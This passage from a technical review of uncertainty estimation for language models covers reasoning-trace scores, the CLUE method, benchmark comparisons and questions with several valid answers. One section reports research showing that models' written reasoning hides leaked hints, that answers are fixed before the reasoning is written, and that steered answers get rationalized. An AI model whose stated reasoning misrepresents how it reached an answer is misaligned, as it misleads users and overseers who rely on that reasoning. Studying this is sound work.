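A reasoning model's written reasoning, called its trace, can supply an uncertainty score without further sampling. Some methods use the trace's token probabilities. *CoT-UQ* (2025) has the model pick out keywords from each step and rate their importance to the answer, so that existing uncertainty scores can focus on them. *GUT* (2026) treats each step as a node in a graph and averages the uncertainty of selected tokens in that step. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) measures how uncertainty changes over the whole trace. On school arithmetic, uncertainty falls in much the same way for right and wrong answers, but the averages differ in some parts of the trace, and the shape of the curve helps to predict correctness.

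Other methods need only the text. For clinical exam questions, Testoni and Calixto counted the tokens, self-directed questions and uses of "Wait" in each trace. They trained a linear regression on 40% of the graded answers and tested it on the rest. On common specialties, its AUROC and calibration came close to those of semantic entropy, which needed ten answers per question. On less common specialties, the counts still worked for DeepSeek-R1-70B but brought little improvement for s1.1-32B, the other model tested.

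The regression also showed that, for traces of the same length with the same number of questions, each additional "Wait" lowered the predicted chance of a correct answer for DeepSeek but raised it for s1.1. The word may be a sign of confusion in DeepSeek and of useful checking in s1.1.

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, try to separate doubt from checking. They count hedges such as "maybe" and checks such as "let me verify", using word lists built for each model from 90 unlabelled traces, and compute

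hedge-to-verify ratio = hedges / (checks + 1).

A trace with three hedges has a ratio of 3 if it contains no checks and 1 if it contains two. Across seven models and three sets of multiple-choice questions, the ratio had a mean AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.741 for semantic entropy. Combining the ratio with the model's stated confidence raised its mean AUROC to 0.790. A simpler combination of trace length and stated confidence reached 0.775, and the difference was not statistically significant.

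About a quarter of the traces contained no hedges, and 96.1% of the answers that followed these traces were correct, compared with roughly 80% overall. Pandey and colleagues argue that the true figure is 99.4%, because most of the 54 apparent errors came from faulty answer keys, formatting or ambiguous questions. But they rechecked only the answers marked wrong in this group, so the corrected figure can't be compared with the uncorrected accuracy of the other traces.

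How often the rule applies depends heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used no hedges in 53% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in under 1%. The providers of these two models and Grok 4.1 Fast release only summaries of the reasoning, so a hedge may be missing because of how the summary was written.

Hedges in ordinary answers are less informative. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedge in 75.3% of wrong answers, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. When a question lacked necessary context, as the question about President Bush does, only 5.7% of the attempted answers stated an assumption or noted the missing context. What a phrase indicates about correctness also varies with the task. "I think" was a relatively good sign in GPT-4o's answers to science questions, but *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) found such phrases more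 often in incorrect reasoning when models classified classroom talk.

Trace length has a similar problem. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one on four benchmarks, but the lengths overlapped too much to judge a single answer by length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.929 for length on competition mathematics. The AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220 when the signal was fitted on one benchmark and applied to another. Length worked equally well for models without special training in reasoning.

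### Explaining why a model is uncertain

Unlike these scores, the fact-checking method CLUE, from *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025), tries to identify the source of a model's doubt when the model has a claim and several passages of evidence. If the claim is that a vitamin prevents colds, and one passage reports fewer colds among people who took it while another reports no difference, CLUE's explanation should point to this conflict.

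The program first computes the entropy over three verdicts: that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. It then selects the final-layer attention head that matters most to the verdict. It treats the attention between words in different texts as links in a graph and looks for densely linked groups, each of which gives a pair of related phrases. GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The program puts the three most important pairs into the prompt, and the original model writes its verdict and explains its uncertainty.

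A second version also steers the model's attention toward the chosen phrases while it writes. In 100 attention heads, the program multiplies the weights on all other words by 0.01, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Phrases that originally received 20% of a head's attention now receive 96%.

To test faithfulness, Sun and colleagues inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input and measured how much the entropy changed. If explanations reflect the model's uncertainty, the inserted word should appear in them more often when it changes the entropy more. When Sun and colleagues simply asked for an explanation, the correlation between the change in entropy and mentions of the word was negative, from −0.13 to −0.03 across three models and two datasets. With CLUE and steering, it rose to between 0.02 and 0.10, but even a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation. The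 explanations also covered less than half of the phrase pairs they were supposed to describe.

Twelve people ranked explanations of 40 claims, and two of the three explanations for each claim came from CLUE. One of CLUE's explanations came first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 68% of the time, but random rankings would have put one first 67% of the time. Participants slightly preferred the version without steering, although it scored lower on the automatic test of faithfulness.

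CLUE explains only uncertainty that comes from the supplied evidence. When a model guesses the painter's birth year from memory, there is no evidence for CLUE to compare.

### Whether the reasoning produced the answer

As with attention weights, a score based on a trace can work even if the trace doesn't fully reflect how the model reached its answer. But a user who reads an explanation to judge an answer needs the explanation to reflect how the model produced it.

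A model's written reasoning often leaves out important influences on its answer. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), prompts that leaked an answer raised accuracy to as much as 87%, but models acknowledged the leak in their reasoning in only 1–3% of cases. They acknowledged hints more often, in 17–47% of cases, when the hints played on their tendency to agree with users. Wrong hints also changed answers, so written reasoning can present an error that came from the prompt as the model's own calculation.

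Models can also settle on an answer before writing any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five models with up to nine billion parameters on questions with two options. A simple classifier predicted the final answer from the hidden state just before the reasoning began. Its AUROC was above 0.98 on questions about anachronisms and social norms, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logic problems, where reasoning improved accuracy most. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of the correct answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

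They then pushed the hidden states towards the wrong answer while the model wrote. In one case, the model changed its answer to a sports question and supported the new answer with the claim that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". In other cases, it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of rationalization when they steered reasoning models' decisions about whether to use a tool. These experiments imposed the decision, so they show that reasoning can adapt to a fixed answer, but not how often this happens in normal use.

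Larger models can also settle on an answer early, at least on easy questions. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B in *Reasoning Theater*. They trained a classifier to predict the final answer from the hidden states at each point in a reasoning trace, and had another language model try to predict it from the text alone. On general exam questions, which mostly require recall, the classifier could predict the answer long before the other model could. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's hidden states and text became informative about the answer at about the same rate, which suggests that the written reasoning helped produce the answer.

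*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) studied only questions on which reasoning helped. The researchers cut each reasoning trace after every sentence and forced the model to answer. In most traces, a single sentence sharply raised the probability of the final answer, which then stayed high. This often happened after 13–23% of the trace for Gemma 4 and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. The models kept hedging and rechecking afterwards, with almost no effect on the answer. An uncertainty estimate based on counting words like "maybe" would wrongly include these later hedges as signs of doubt.

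Boppana and colleagues nevertheless found that backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost exclusively in traces where the classifier's prediction also shifted substantially, though not consistently at the same point in the trace. Scalena and colleagues found that traces in which the model first favoured a different answer were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final one (688 tokens compared with 306). Counts over a whole trace can therefore indicate that a question was difficult for the model, even though a particular "Wait" may come after the model has settled on its answer.

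## Why the methods rank answers differently

Papers that introduce an uncertainty score usually report that it beats the alternatives, so the top-ranked method varies from paper to paper. Rankings also differ between benchmarks that don't promote a new method. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues found that sequence probability and two closely related scores did best on average. Ou and colleagues instead found that the degree measure and the eigenvalue sum, which summarize agreement among sampled answers, did best.

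### Four tasks, four winners

Agnimo and colleagues computed 46 scores for Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B on four tasks, each with its own definition of an error. RAGTruth contains summaries, answers about a passage and descriptions of data. A response counts as an error if human annotators marked any part as unsupported by the source text, even if that part is true. In PreciseWikiQA, the model answers questions about short facts from Wikipedia without seeing the article. In LongWiki, it writes long answers, and each is graded by how many of its claims Wikipedia supports. In NonExistentRefusal, it is asked about invented things and should reject the premise. The models date from 2023 because RAGTruth's human labels cover only responses from a few models of that period.

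The table gives the average AUROC over the three models. Claim-conditioned probability counts a token as uncertain only if its likely alternatives would change the meaning of the claim.

| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
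| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Semantic density | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Degree (entailment) | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| AttentionScore | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| RAUQ | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Answer length | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

No score led on more than one task. Agreement measures based on contradiction did best on LongWiki, at 0.65. RAUQ, which had the best average in its developers' comparison, did about as well here as perplexity.

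For a given model, the rankings of the scores on two different tasks had an average Kendall's tau of only 0.09 to 0.13, which means they put about 55% of score pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Rankings agreed more between models on the same task, with a tau of 0.71 on LongWiki, 0.66 on PreciseWikiQA, 0.34 on RAGTruth and 0.30 on NonExistentRefusal. Testing another model on the same task is therefore a better guide to choosing a score than testing the same model on another task.

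The methods that performed worst were more consistent across tasks and models than those that performed best. The Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the bottom five in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. On RAGTruth, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.27, so reversing its ranking would give 0.73. Length may explain this, because unsupported responses tend to be longer, and averaging hidden states over more tokens usually gives a point closer to the centre of the distribution.

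Some AUROCs are low because the labels are hard to predict. Agnimo and colleagues also tested AlignScore, a model trained to judge whether one text supports another, using a reference text. It reached 0.90 on PreciseWikiQA but only 0.71 on RAGTruth and 0.67 on LongWiki, not far above the best uncertainty scores. The refusal results are less certain than the others because Llama 2 7B rejected only 72 of the 2,000 false premises.

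### Answer length

Counting the tokens in a response gave an AUROC of 0.75 on RAGTruth and 0.87 on NonExistentRefusal with Llama 2 13B. The average AUROC for length over the four tasks was about 0.62, and only three of the 46 uncertainty scores had a higher average.

Length predicts errors on RAGTruth because a single unsupported detail makes the whole response count as an error. With Llama 2 13B, the share of errors rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest. This rise could occur even if sentences in long responses were as accurate as those in short ones. If every sentence had a 10% chance of containing an unsupported detail, 27% of 3-sentence responses and 85% of 18-sentence responses would be errors. On the refusal task, declining to answer probably takes fewer words than describing something that doesn't exist.

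This also helps explain why sequence probability and perplexity can give opposite results, even though they use the same token probabilities. With Llama 2 13B on NonExistentRefusal, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.76 and perplexity had 0.25. Suppose a correct refusal has 40 tokens with an average −ln p of 0.5, and an invented description has 200 tokens with an average of 0.3. The totals are 20 and 60, so sequence probability rates the description as less reliable, while perplexity uses the averages and rates the refusal as less reliable. Dividing by length makes sense when length is unrelated to correctness, but here it removes the effect of length, which is the most useful part of the signal.

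To test whether the scores measure anything besides length, Agnimo and colleagues divided the RAGTruth responses into five groups of similar length. Within these groups, length had an average AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57. Sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability scored between 0.64 and 0.75 in every group for Mistral, but fell to near or below 0.5 for both Llama models. So sequence probability detected something besides length in Mistral's responses, while most of its success with Llama came from length.

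AttentionScore is harder to interpret. The version in this benchmark sums the logarithms of the attention weights over all tokens, including those of the prompt, while other versions average them. A sum grows with length, and the score correlated with the token count at 0.61. That may be one reason it did so well here after coming near the bottom in Vazhentsev and colleagues' tests. But length doesn't fully explain the result, because the score's AUROC with Llama 2 13B still ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 within the five groups, and was higher for longer responses.

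### Scores that nearly duplicate each other

Some elaborate scores rank answers much as sequence probability does. Agnimo and colleagues found Spearman's rank correlations of at least 0.78 between every pair of three scores: sequence probability, claim-conditioned probability and CocoaMSP. The three require very different amounts of computation. Claim-conditioned probability runs an NLI classifier on up to ten alternatives for each token, while CocoaMSP samples ten more answers and measures how similar they are.

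The formula for CocoaMSP shows why it stays close to sequence probability. If u is −ln P(y | x) and Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between texts i and j in a set of K, the score is

u × (1/K²) Σ (1 − Sᵢⱼ).

For responses of different lengths, u might range from 2 to 60, while the average dissimilarity might range only from 0.2 to 0.6, so their product depends mostly on u. The dissimilarity matters when two answers have similar probabilities, or when the samples agree almost perfectly, which pulls the score towards zero.

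On average, the ten extra answers brought no benefit, since CocoaMSP and sequence probability both had a mean AUROC of about 0.64. CocoaMSP was better on LongWiki (0.61 compared with 0.56) and slightly better on PreciseWikiQA, but its worse result on the refusal task (0.60 compared with 0.67) cancelled out these gains.

The version of eccentricity that uses contradictions between sampled answers correlated only weakly with the other leading scores. It had an AUROC of 0.74 on PreciseWikiQA, so it probably detects some errors that token probabilities miss. This makes it a natural candidate to combine with sequence probability. But a low correlation alone doesn't guarantee that the combination would work better, because random scores would also correlate weakly with every other score.

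### A benchmark with another winner

Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods on trivia questions (TriviaQA), school arithmetic (GSM8K) and programming problems (HumanEval). They used two Qwen3 models, two Llama 3.2 models and DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model accessed through a web service. The degree measure and the eigenvalue sum had the best average rank when the models answered without first writing out their reasoning. Sequence probability came next, so it is a strong baseline on both benchmarks.

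A method with a good average rank wasn't necessarily the best for a particular model. The table shows AUROCs on TriviaQA for answers given directly. BSDetector combines agreement among samples with the model's judgement of its own answer.

| Score | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.858 | 0.487 | not tested |
| Sequence probability | 0.847 | 0.597 | not tested |
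| BSDetector | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.582 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.753 | 0.814 | not tested |
| Degree | 0.757 | 0.836 | 0.573 |

P(True) was the best of these scores for Qwen3 4B and no better than guessing for Llama 3.2 3B. Ou and colleagues suggest that self-evaluation methods depend on how well a model can judge its own output. The degree measure has a good average because it did fairly well with all four small models. The overall ranking leaves out DeepSeek-V3, for which the measure was only slightly better than guessing on trivia, possibly because a stronger model gives the same answer in nearly every sample, right or wrong, so most questions get the same score.

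How the ranks are averaged also affects the result. Ou and colleagues average the ranks over seven metrics: three for ranking, three for calibration and one for coverage. Their coverage metric is the area under the curve of error rate against the share of answers kept, and one of the ranking metrics is the corresponding area for accuracy. The two areas add up to 100% for each score, apart from rounding, so the average counts the same curve twice.

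Eccentricity's low score on TriviaQA with Llama 3.2 3B looks like the result of a difference in implementation. Its AUROC was 0.26, while the other graph measures, which summarize the same kind of similarities, scored about 0.84. Reversing the sign of the score would give an AUROC of 0.74, the same as the contradiction-based version of eccentricity had on PreciseWikiQA in the other benchmark.

Asking the models to reason in writing changed the results on arithmetic more than the choice of method did. For Qwen3 1.7B, the AUROC of the degree measure rose from 0.457 to 0.884, and that of semantic entropy from 0.459 to 0.742. Without written reasoning, the model got roughly 98% of the problems wrong, so there were very few correct answers to distinguish from the wrong ones. On programming problems, reasoning made the scores slightly worse on average. Agreement is also harder to measure for code,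 because two correct programs can look very different and the usual classifiers compare the meaning of sentences.

Much of the disagreement between the two benchmarks comes from their tasks. Agreement among samples worked well on short factual questions in both, with the degree measure scoring 0.75 on PreciseWikiQA. But Agnimo and colleagues also tested summaries and prompts with false premises, which Ou and colleagues did not, and the entailment-based degree measure did worse than guessing on these.

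### Semantic entropy in different studies

A method's reputation can depend heavily on the test, as the results for semantic entropy show. Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.790. Agnimo and colleagues found an average of about 0.55 over the four tasks in their benchmark, and Grünefeld and colleagues also found 0.55 on trivia questions when they compared the method with gradient norms. Ou and colleagues reported between 0.70 and 0.81 on trivia questions with four small models, so the method's age alone does not explain the low scores.

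In the 2024 study, grouping answers by meaning raised the AUROC by about 0.1 over plain entropy. In the newer benchmark, it achieved almost nothing:

| | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain entropy over sampled answers | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

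This is expected for long responses, because semantic entropy reduces to plain entropy if nearly every response forms its own group. The benchmark applied the method to whole responses, not to separate claims as Farquhar and colleagues did with biographies.

The results on PreciseWikiQA need another explanation, because its questions have short answers. Counting the distinct meanings had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for semantic entropy, although both methods used the same ten answers and the same classifier. The classifier therefore found useful groups, and weighting them by their sequence probabilities seems to have made the score worse. Those probabilities depend on an answer's length and wording as well as its meaning. The weights made little difference in the 2024 study, so they don't always make the score worse.

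A user who has already sampled ten short answers could compute both scores and check which works better on a few hundred graded examples.

### The definition of a correct answer

The rule for marking answers can favour some uncertainty scores over others. Suppose the reference answer is "Edinburgh" and a model writes "The capital of Scotland is the city of Edinburgh". One of its nine words matches, so the precision is 1/9, the recall is 1, and their harmonic mean, called F1, is 0.2. A marking program that requires an F1 of at least 0.5 would mark this correct answer wrong. Sequence probability would probably also rate the sentence as less reliable than the single word, because a longer answer multiplies more probabilities. The score would then appear to detect an error when both the score and the marking rule were responding to length.

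Agnimo and colleagues cite Santilli and colleagues, who showed that this kind of bias can make answer length perform about as well as far more principled scores. They also cite Ielanskyi and colleagues, who found that changing the marking rule substantially changes how the methods rank.

Their own LongWiki task has a similar weakness. If s of the m claims in a response are supported, its precision is s/m and its recall is s/32, capped at 1. A response counts as an error when its F1 is below 0.5. A response with ten claims, all of them supported, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.31, so its F1 is 0.48 and it counts as an error. Uncertainty scores can't be expected to detect that a response is too short, which may partly explain why so many of them scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on this task.

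Replacing the language model that marked the answers had less effect. Agnimo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B as the judge on three of the tasks, then repeated the analysis with Qwen2.5 72B. Correlations between the two resulting rankings of the uncertainty scores ranged from 0.906 to 0.995. For Mistral's long answers, the ranking hardly changed even though the judges agreed on only 72% of the right-or-wrong labels. This is reassuring about the choice of judge, but both judges applied the same rules, so the test doesn't show whether different rules would change the ranking.

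The choice between AUROC and PRR also mattered little. Their rankings correlated at between 0.91 and 0.98 across the 12 combinations of task and model. In this benchmark at least, the task and the marking rule are more likely than the metric to explain why a score looks good.

### Where a score takes its measurement

Scores also differ in which part of the model's computation they use. Liang and colleagues put these parts in order. Each attention head and feed-forward block computes a vector, called an update, and the network adds the updates together to form a hidden state. The hidden state determines the token probabilities, which in turn determine the distribution over meanings:

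component updates → hidden states → token probabilities → distribution over meanings.

Each arrow is a fixed calculation, so anything that can be computed from a later stage could also be computed from an earlier one. The reverse is impossible because every step discards information:

- **Addition** hides which component contributed what. Updates of 3 and −1 give the same total as updates of 1 and 1.
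- **The output layer** first rescales the hidden state to a standard size, so doubling the whole vector has no effect on the token probabilities.
- **Grouping by meaning** discards the wording. Probabilities of 0.5 for "Paris" and 0.4 for "It's Paris" become 0.9 for one meaning, as would 0.8 and 0.1.

Liang and colleagues derive a rule for choosing where to measure. If two cases are identical at some stage but differ in the quantity of interest, no score that uses only that stage or later ones can distinguish them. Suppose answers based on updates of 3 and −1 were usually wrong and answers based on updates of 1 and 1 were usually right. Both pairs sum to 2, so the hidden states would be the same, and only a score that used the separate updates could detect the difference. If the quantity of interest depends only on the meaning of the answers, the distribution over meanings is enough to estimate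 it.

The ordering assumes complete information about each stage, but real scores are based on only part of it. One run gives the token probabilities along a single answer, which don't show what the model would say in nine other runs. Sampling can therefore provide information that a score based on the hidden states of one run lacks.

Liang and colleagues trained small classifiers on graded answers to measure how much information about correctness each stage adds. They started with features of 20 sampled answers and their meanings, then added token probabilities, hidden states and component updates from one run. The table gives the AUROCs for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. PopQA contains questions about facts of varying popularity.

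| Features | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| With token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| With hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| With component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

The results mostly follow the predicted order, but the gains are small. For Llama 3.1 8B, all the additional features together raised the AUROC by 0.018 on TriviaQA and 0.007 on MMLU. Each row includes the features of the rows above it, so the AUROC should rise anyway, and the rise only weakly supports the theory. The sizes of the gains are more informative. Hidden states helped most with confident errors, where token probabilities are a poor indicator of mistakes.

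### Why more information may not help

Sometimes the additional information made the classifier slightly worse. Adding component updates lowered the AUROC on PopQA from 0.965 to 0.960, and adding token probabilities for the base version of Qwen2.5 lowered it from 0.909 to 0.906. Llama 2 7B computes 1,056 updates for every token, one from each attention head and feed-forward block. Each update is a vector of 4,096 numbers, for a total of about 4.3 million. A classifier trained on a few thousand graded answers can easily find chance patterns in so many numbers.

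The information a step discards may also be irrelevant. Liang and colleagues found that variation in wording among answers with the same meaning correlated only weakly with correctness, so grouping answers by meaning loses little information about correctness. They also separated each hidden state into a part that strongly affects the token probabilities and a part that barely does. The second part predicted correctness well by itself but added almost nothing to the first, because both contained much the same information.

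A fixed formula uses only part of the information available to it. Liang and colleagues compared each of four established scores with a classifier trained on the same stage, and no score did better than its classifier. Semantic entropy came close, while a simplified version of RAUQ fell furthest behind, although it draws on the earliest stage. INSIDE, which measures how widely the hidden states of sampled answers are spread, did no better than chance on MMLU because single-letter answers have nearly identical hidden states.

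In the benchmark by Agnimo and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.50 on PreciseWikiQA, the same as guessing, even though it uses the model's hidden states. Counting the distinct meanings among ten answers scored 0.73.

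## Errors and ambiguities that the scores misread

The ranking of uncertainty scores varies by task, but nearly all the scores are unreliable on two kinds of question. On some questions, the model repeats a false answer with high probability, as the imagined model does with the Great Wall. Other questions, such as the one about Bush's vice-president, have several valid answers, so a model that divides its probability among them looks unsure.

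### How often models repeat the same error

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat an error. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. For each question, they took a model's greedy answer and sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and an NLI classifier judged all 16 answers equivalent. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more common, so they make up a larger share of a bigger model's errors.

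Tan and colleagues then tested detection methods on two sets of answers per model and dataset. Both sets had the same number of right and wrong answers, but the wrong answers in one were all self-consistent, while those in the other all varied. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four models and two datasets.

| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.754 | 0.563 |
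| P(True) | 0.788 | 0.664 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.463 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 0.886 | 0.749 |
| Classifiers on two models' hidden states | 0.922 | 0.828 |

The result for semantic entropy nearly follows from its definition, since errors that repeat in every sample score zero and no right answer can score lower. The other rows are more informative. Token probability was only slightly better than guessing, while the classifier still worked fairly well on a different dataset from its training data. Hidden states therefore contain some information about these errors that the answers don't. Liew and colleagues' results with noisy gradients suggest the same, although Cheang and colleagues had less success with errors based on learned associations.

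Adding a second model helped because models often repeat different errors. When Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. The method gives the second model the question and the first model's answer, trains a classifier on the second model's hidden states, and combines its score with that of the first model's classifier.

On science answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, this raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and to 0.879 with the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model's hidden states alone had an AUROC of 0.874, so much of its advantage may come from its greater knowledge, though that is a less likely explanation for the gain from the smaller model. Neither model would necessarily help with the Great Wall error, since different models are likely to share a popular misconception.

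### Confident errors despite knowledge

A model can also be confidently wrong on a question it can otherwise answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly in one greedy run and five sampled ones, then added text before each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. The other version, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, describes two students preparing for a difficult test.

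Some of the answers became wrong. Simhi and colleagues measured the model's certainty in three ways, including token probability and semantic entropy, and chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were on the certain side of that threshold. About 20% of the wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral 7B, and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version.

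These errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. Of the trivia questions on which Llama 3.1 8B made a confident error with at least one of the two added texts, 27% produced one with both, compared with about 4% for randomly chosen wrong answers. Because the experiment includes only questions that the model can otherwise answer, it shows that a lack of knowledge can't explain all confident errors, but not how common they are overall. Resampling would usually repeat such an error. Rewording might reveal it if the program also changed or removed the added text, but paraphrasing only the question might not.

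Confident errors also seem to be more common in some subjects. *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers* (Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues, 2025) used token entropy to predict errors on multiple-choice questions. With Phi-4, the AUROC was 0.73 on biology and 0.55 on mathematics. The paper's explanation, that mathematics requires reasoning, is at most partial. The AUROC on law was only 0.50, and across all subjects it was 0.59 for questions that needed no complex reasoning and 0.56 for those that did. With Qwen 72B, entropy predicted errors better in every subject, including mathematics (0.73).

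*Position*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, argues that current uncertainty methods are just unsupervised clustering, because most measure whether a model's answers agree with one another rather than whether they are true. That description fits semantic entropy and the graph measures, but not classifiers trained on graded answers, which are supervised and detected many of the repeated errors in Tan and colleagues' tests.

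### Why several valid answers break the usual reasoning

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) argues that common uncertainty scores work only when a question has a single right answer. For example, people with type 1 diabetes lack one hormone, insulin, but there are several medications for type 2 diabetes. The paper is concerned with questions that would still have more than one right answer however much they were clarified.

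They assume that answers fall into K distinct meanings and that every question has a true distribution r over them. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of r. If the model's distribution is p, its epistemic uncertainty is

KL(r ‖ p) = Σ r(y) ln( r(y) / p(y) ),

which is zero only when p equals r. They also assume that a model of this kind could represent r, so that more training could in principle remove the difference.

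When only one answer is right, r gives it a probability of 1, and the formula reduces to −ln p(right answer). High entropy then guarantees high epistemic uncertainty, because a model that spreads its probability widely can't give much to the right answer. If the model gives ten birth years a probability of 0.1 each, the epistemic uncertainty is 2.30 whichever is correct.

Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, which depends on how good the model is. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of at least 0.99 on 80% of questions, and its average −ln p(right answer) over all questions is 0.5. Whenever the confident answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 0.01, so −ln p is at least 4.6. This can happen on at most 0.5/4.6, or 11%, of all questions, since the average would otherwise exceed 0.5, so at most 14% of the confident answers are wrong. The guarantee still allows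 errors like the one about the Great Wall.

When a question has several valid answers, neither guarantee holds. Suppose a model gives Quayle and Cheney a probability of 0.5 each. The epistemic uncertainty is 0 if the true distribution is also an even split, but 0.69 if only Cheney is right. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only this distribution can distinguish them.

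Tomov and colleagues extend the argument to ensembles. If one network gives Quayle a probability of 1 and another gives Cheney a probability of 1, their mutual information is as high as it can be for two answers. But their average is an even split, so if the true distribution is also even, the average has an epistemic uncertainty of 0. This part of the argument is less convincing as a criticism of mutual information, because each network alone is far from the true distribution, and their disagreement correctly shows that.

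### What could escape the argument

The impossibility result applies to scores computed from one distribution over answers, so a method that uses other information might avoid it. Iterative prompting, for example, checks whether a model changes its answer after seeing a wrong one in the prompt. The proof also doesn't cover classifiers on hidden states. Tomov and colleagues tested both methods, and neither worked well on questions with several answers.

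They see more promise in training models to represent their own uncertainty, for instance by learning the joint distribution of several answers to a question. Suppose the training data contains two independently chosen answers to each question. If Quayle and Cheney are equally valid, the two answers will match half the time. If only one name is right and the model doesn't know which, it should predict that the two answers will always match. The probabilities of the pairs therefore distinguish the two cases, even though each name has a probability of 0.5 in both.

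### Experiments with several valid answers

To test their argument, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distribution of answers to each question from how often Wikipedia mentions each answer together with keywords from the question. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. They did this for 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from the AmbigQA dataset.

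They then calculated how often the question with the higher epistemic uncertainty also had the higher score, a measure on the same scale as AUROC. The table shows averages over six models.

| Score | TriviaQA (one answer) | AmbigQA | MAQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Small network trained on hidden states | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
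| Mutual information across three models | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The scores did about as well as guessing on MAQA and somewhat better on AmbigQA, where many questions have one dominant answer. Some scores did worse than guessing on the questions with the most evenly spread answers, because a model with low entropy on such a question is far from the true distribution. Larger models didn't solve the problem. The result for semantic entropy rose from 0.78 with the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.93 with the largest on TriviaQA, but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA.

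Distance from Wikipedia frequencies is a questionable measure of what a model doesn't know. A model that almost always answers "Elsa" and gives "Anna" a probability of 0.01 has an epistemic uncertainty of about 0.89 by this measure, although both answers are right. The most frequently mentioned medication isn't necessarily the one a patient should take. Tomov and colleagues found similar results with other text collections, but acknowledge that nobody has shown models approach these frequencies with unlimited data.

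The decline is much smaller when any valid answer counts as correct, as in *Why Don't You Know?*. For Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, the average PRR of semantic entropy was 0.583 on questions with one answer and 0.551 on questions with several. Sequence probability fell from 0.566 to 0.532. Semantic density fell further, from 0.600 to 0.473, as did stated confidence, from 0.479 to 0.313. A score can therefore still help find wrong answers even if it is a poor measure of how closely the model matches a reference distribution.

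### When the right output is random

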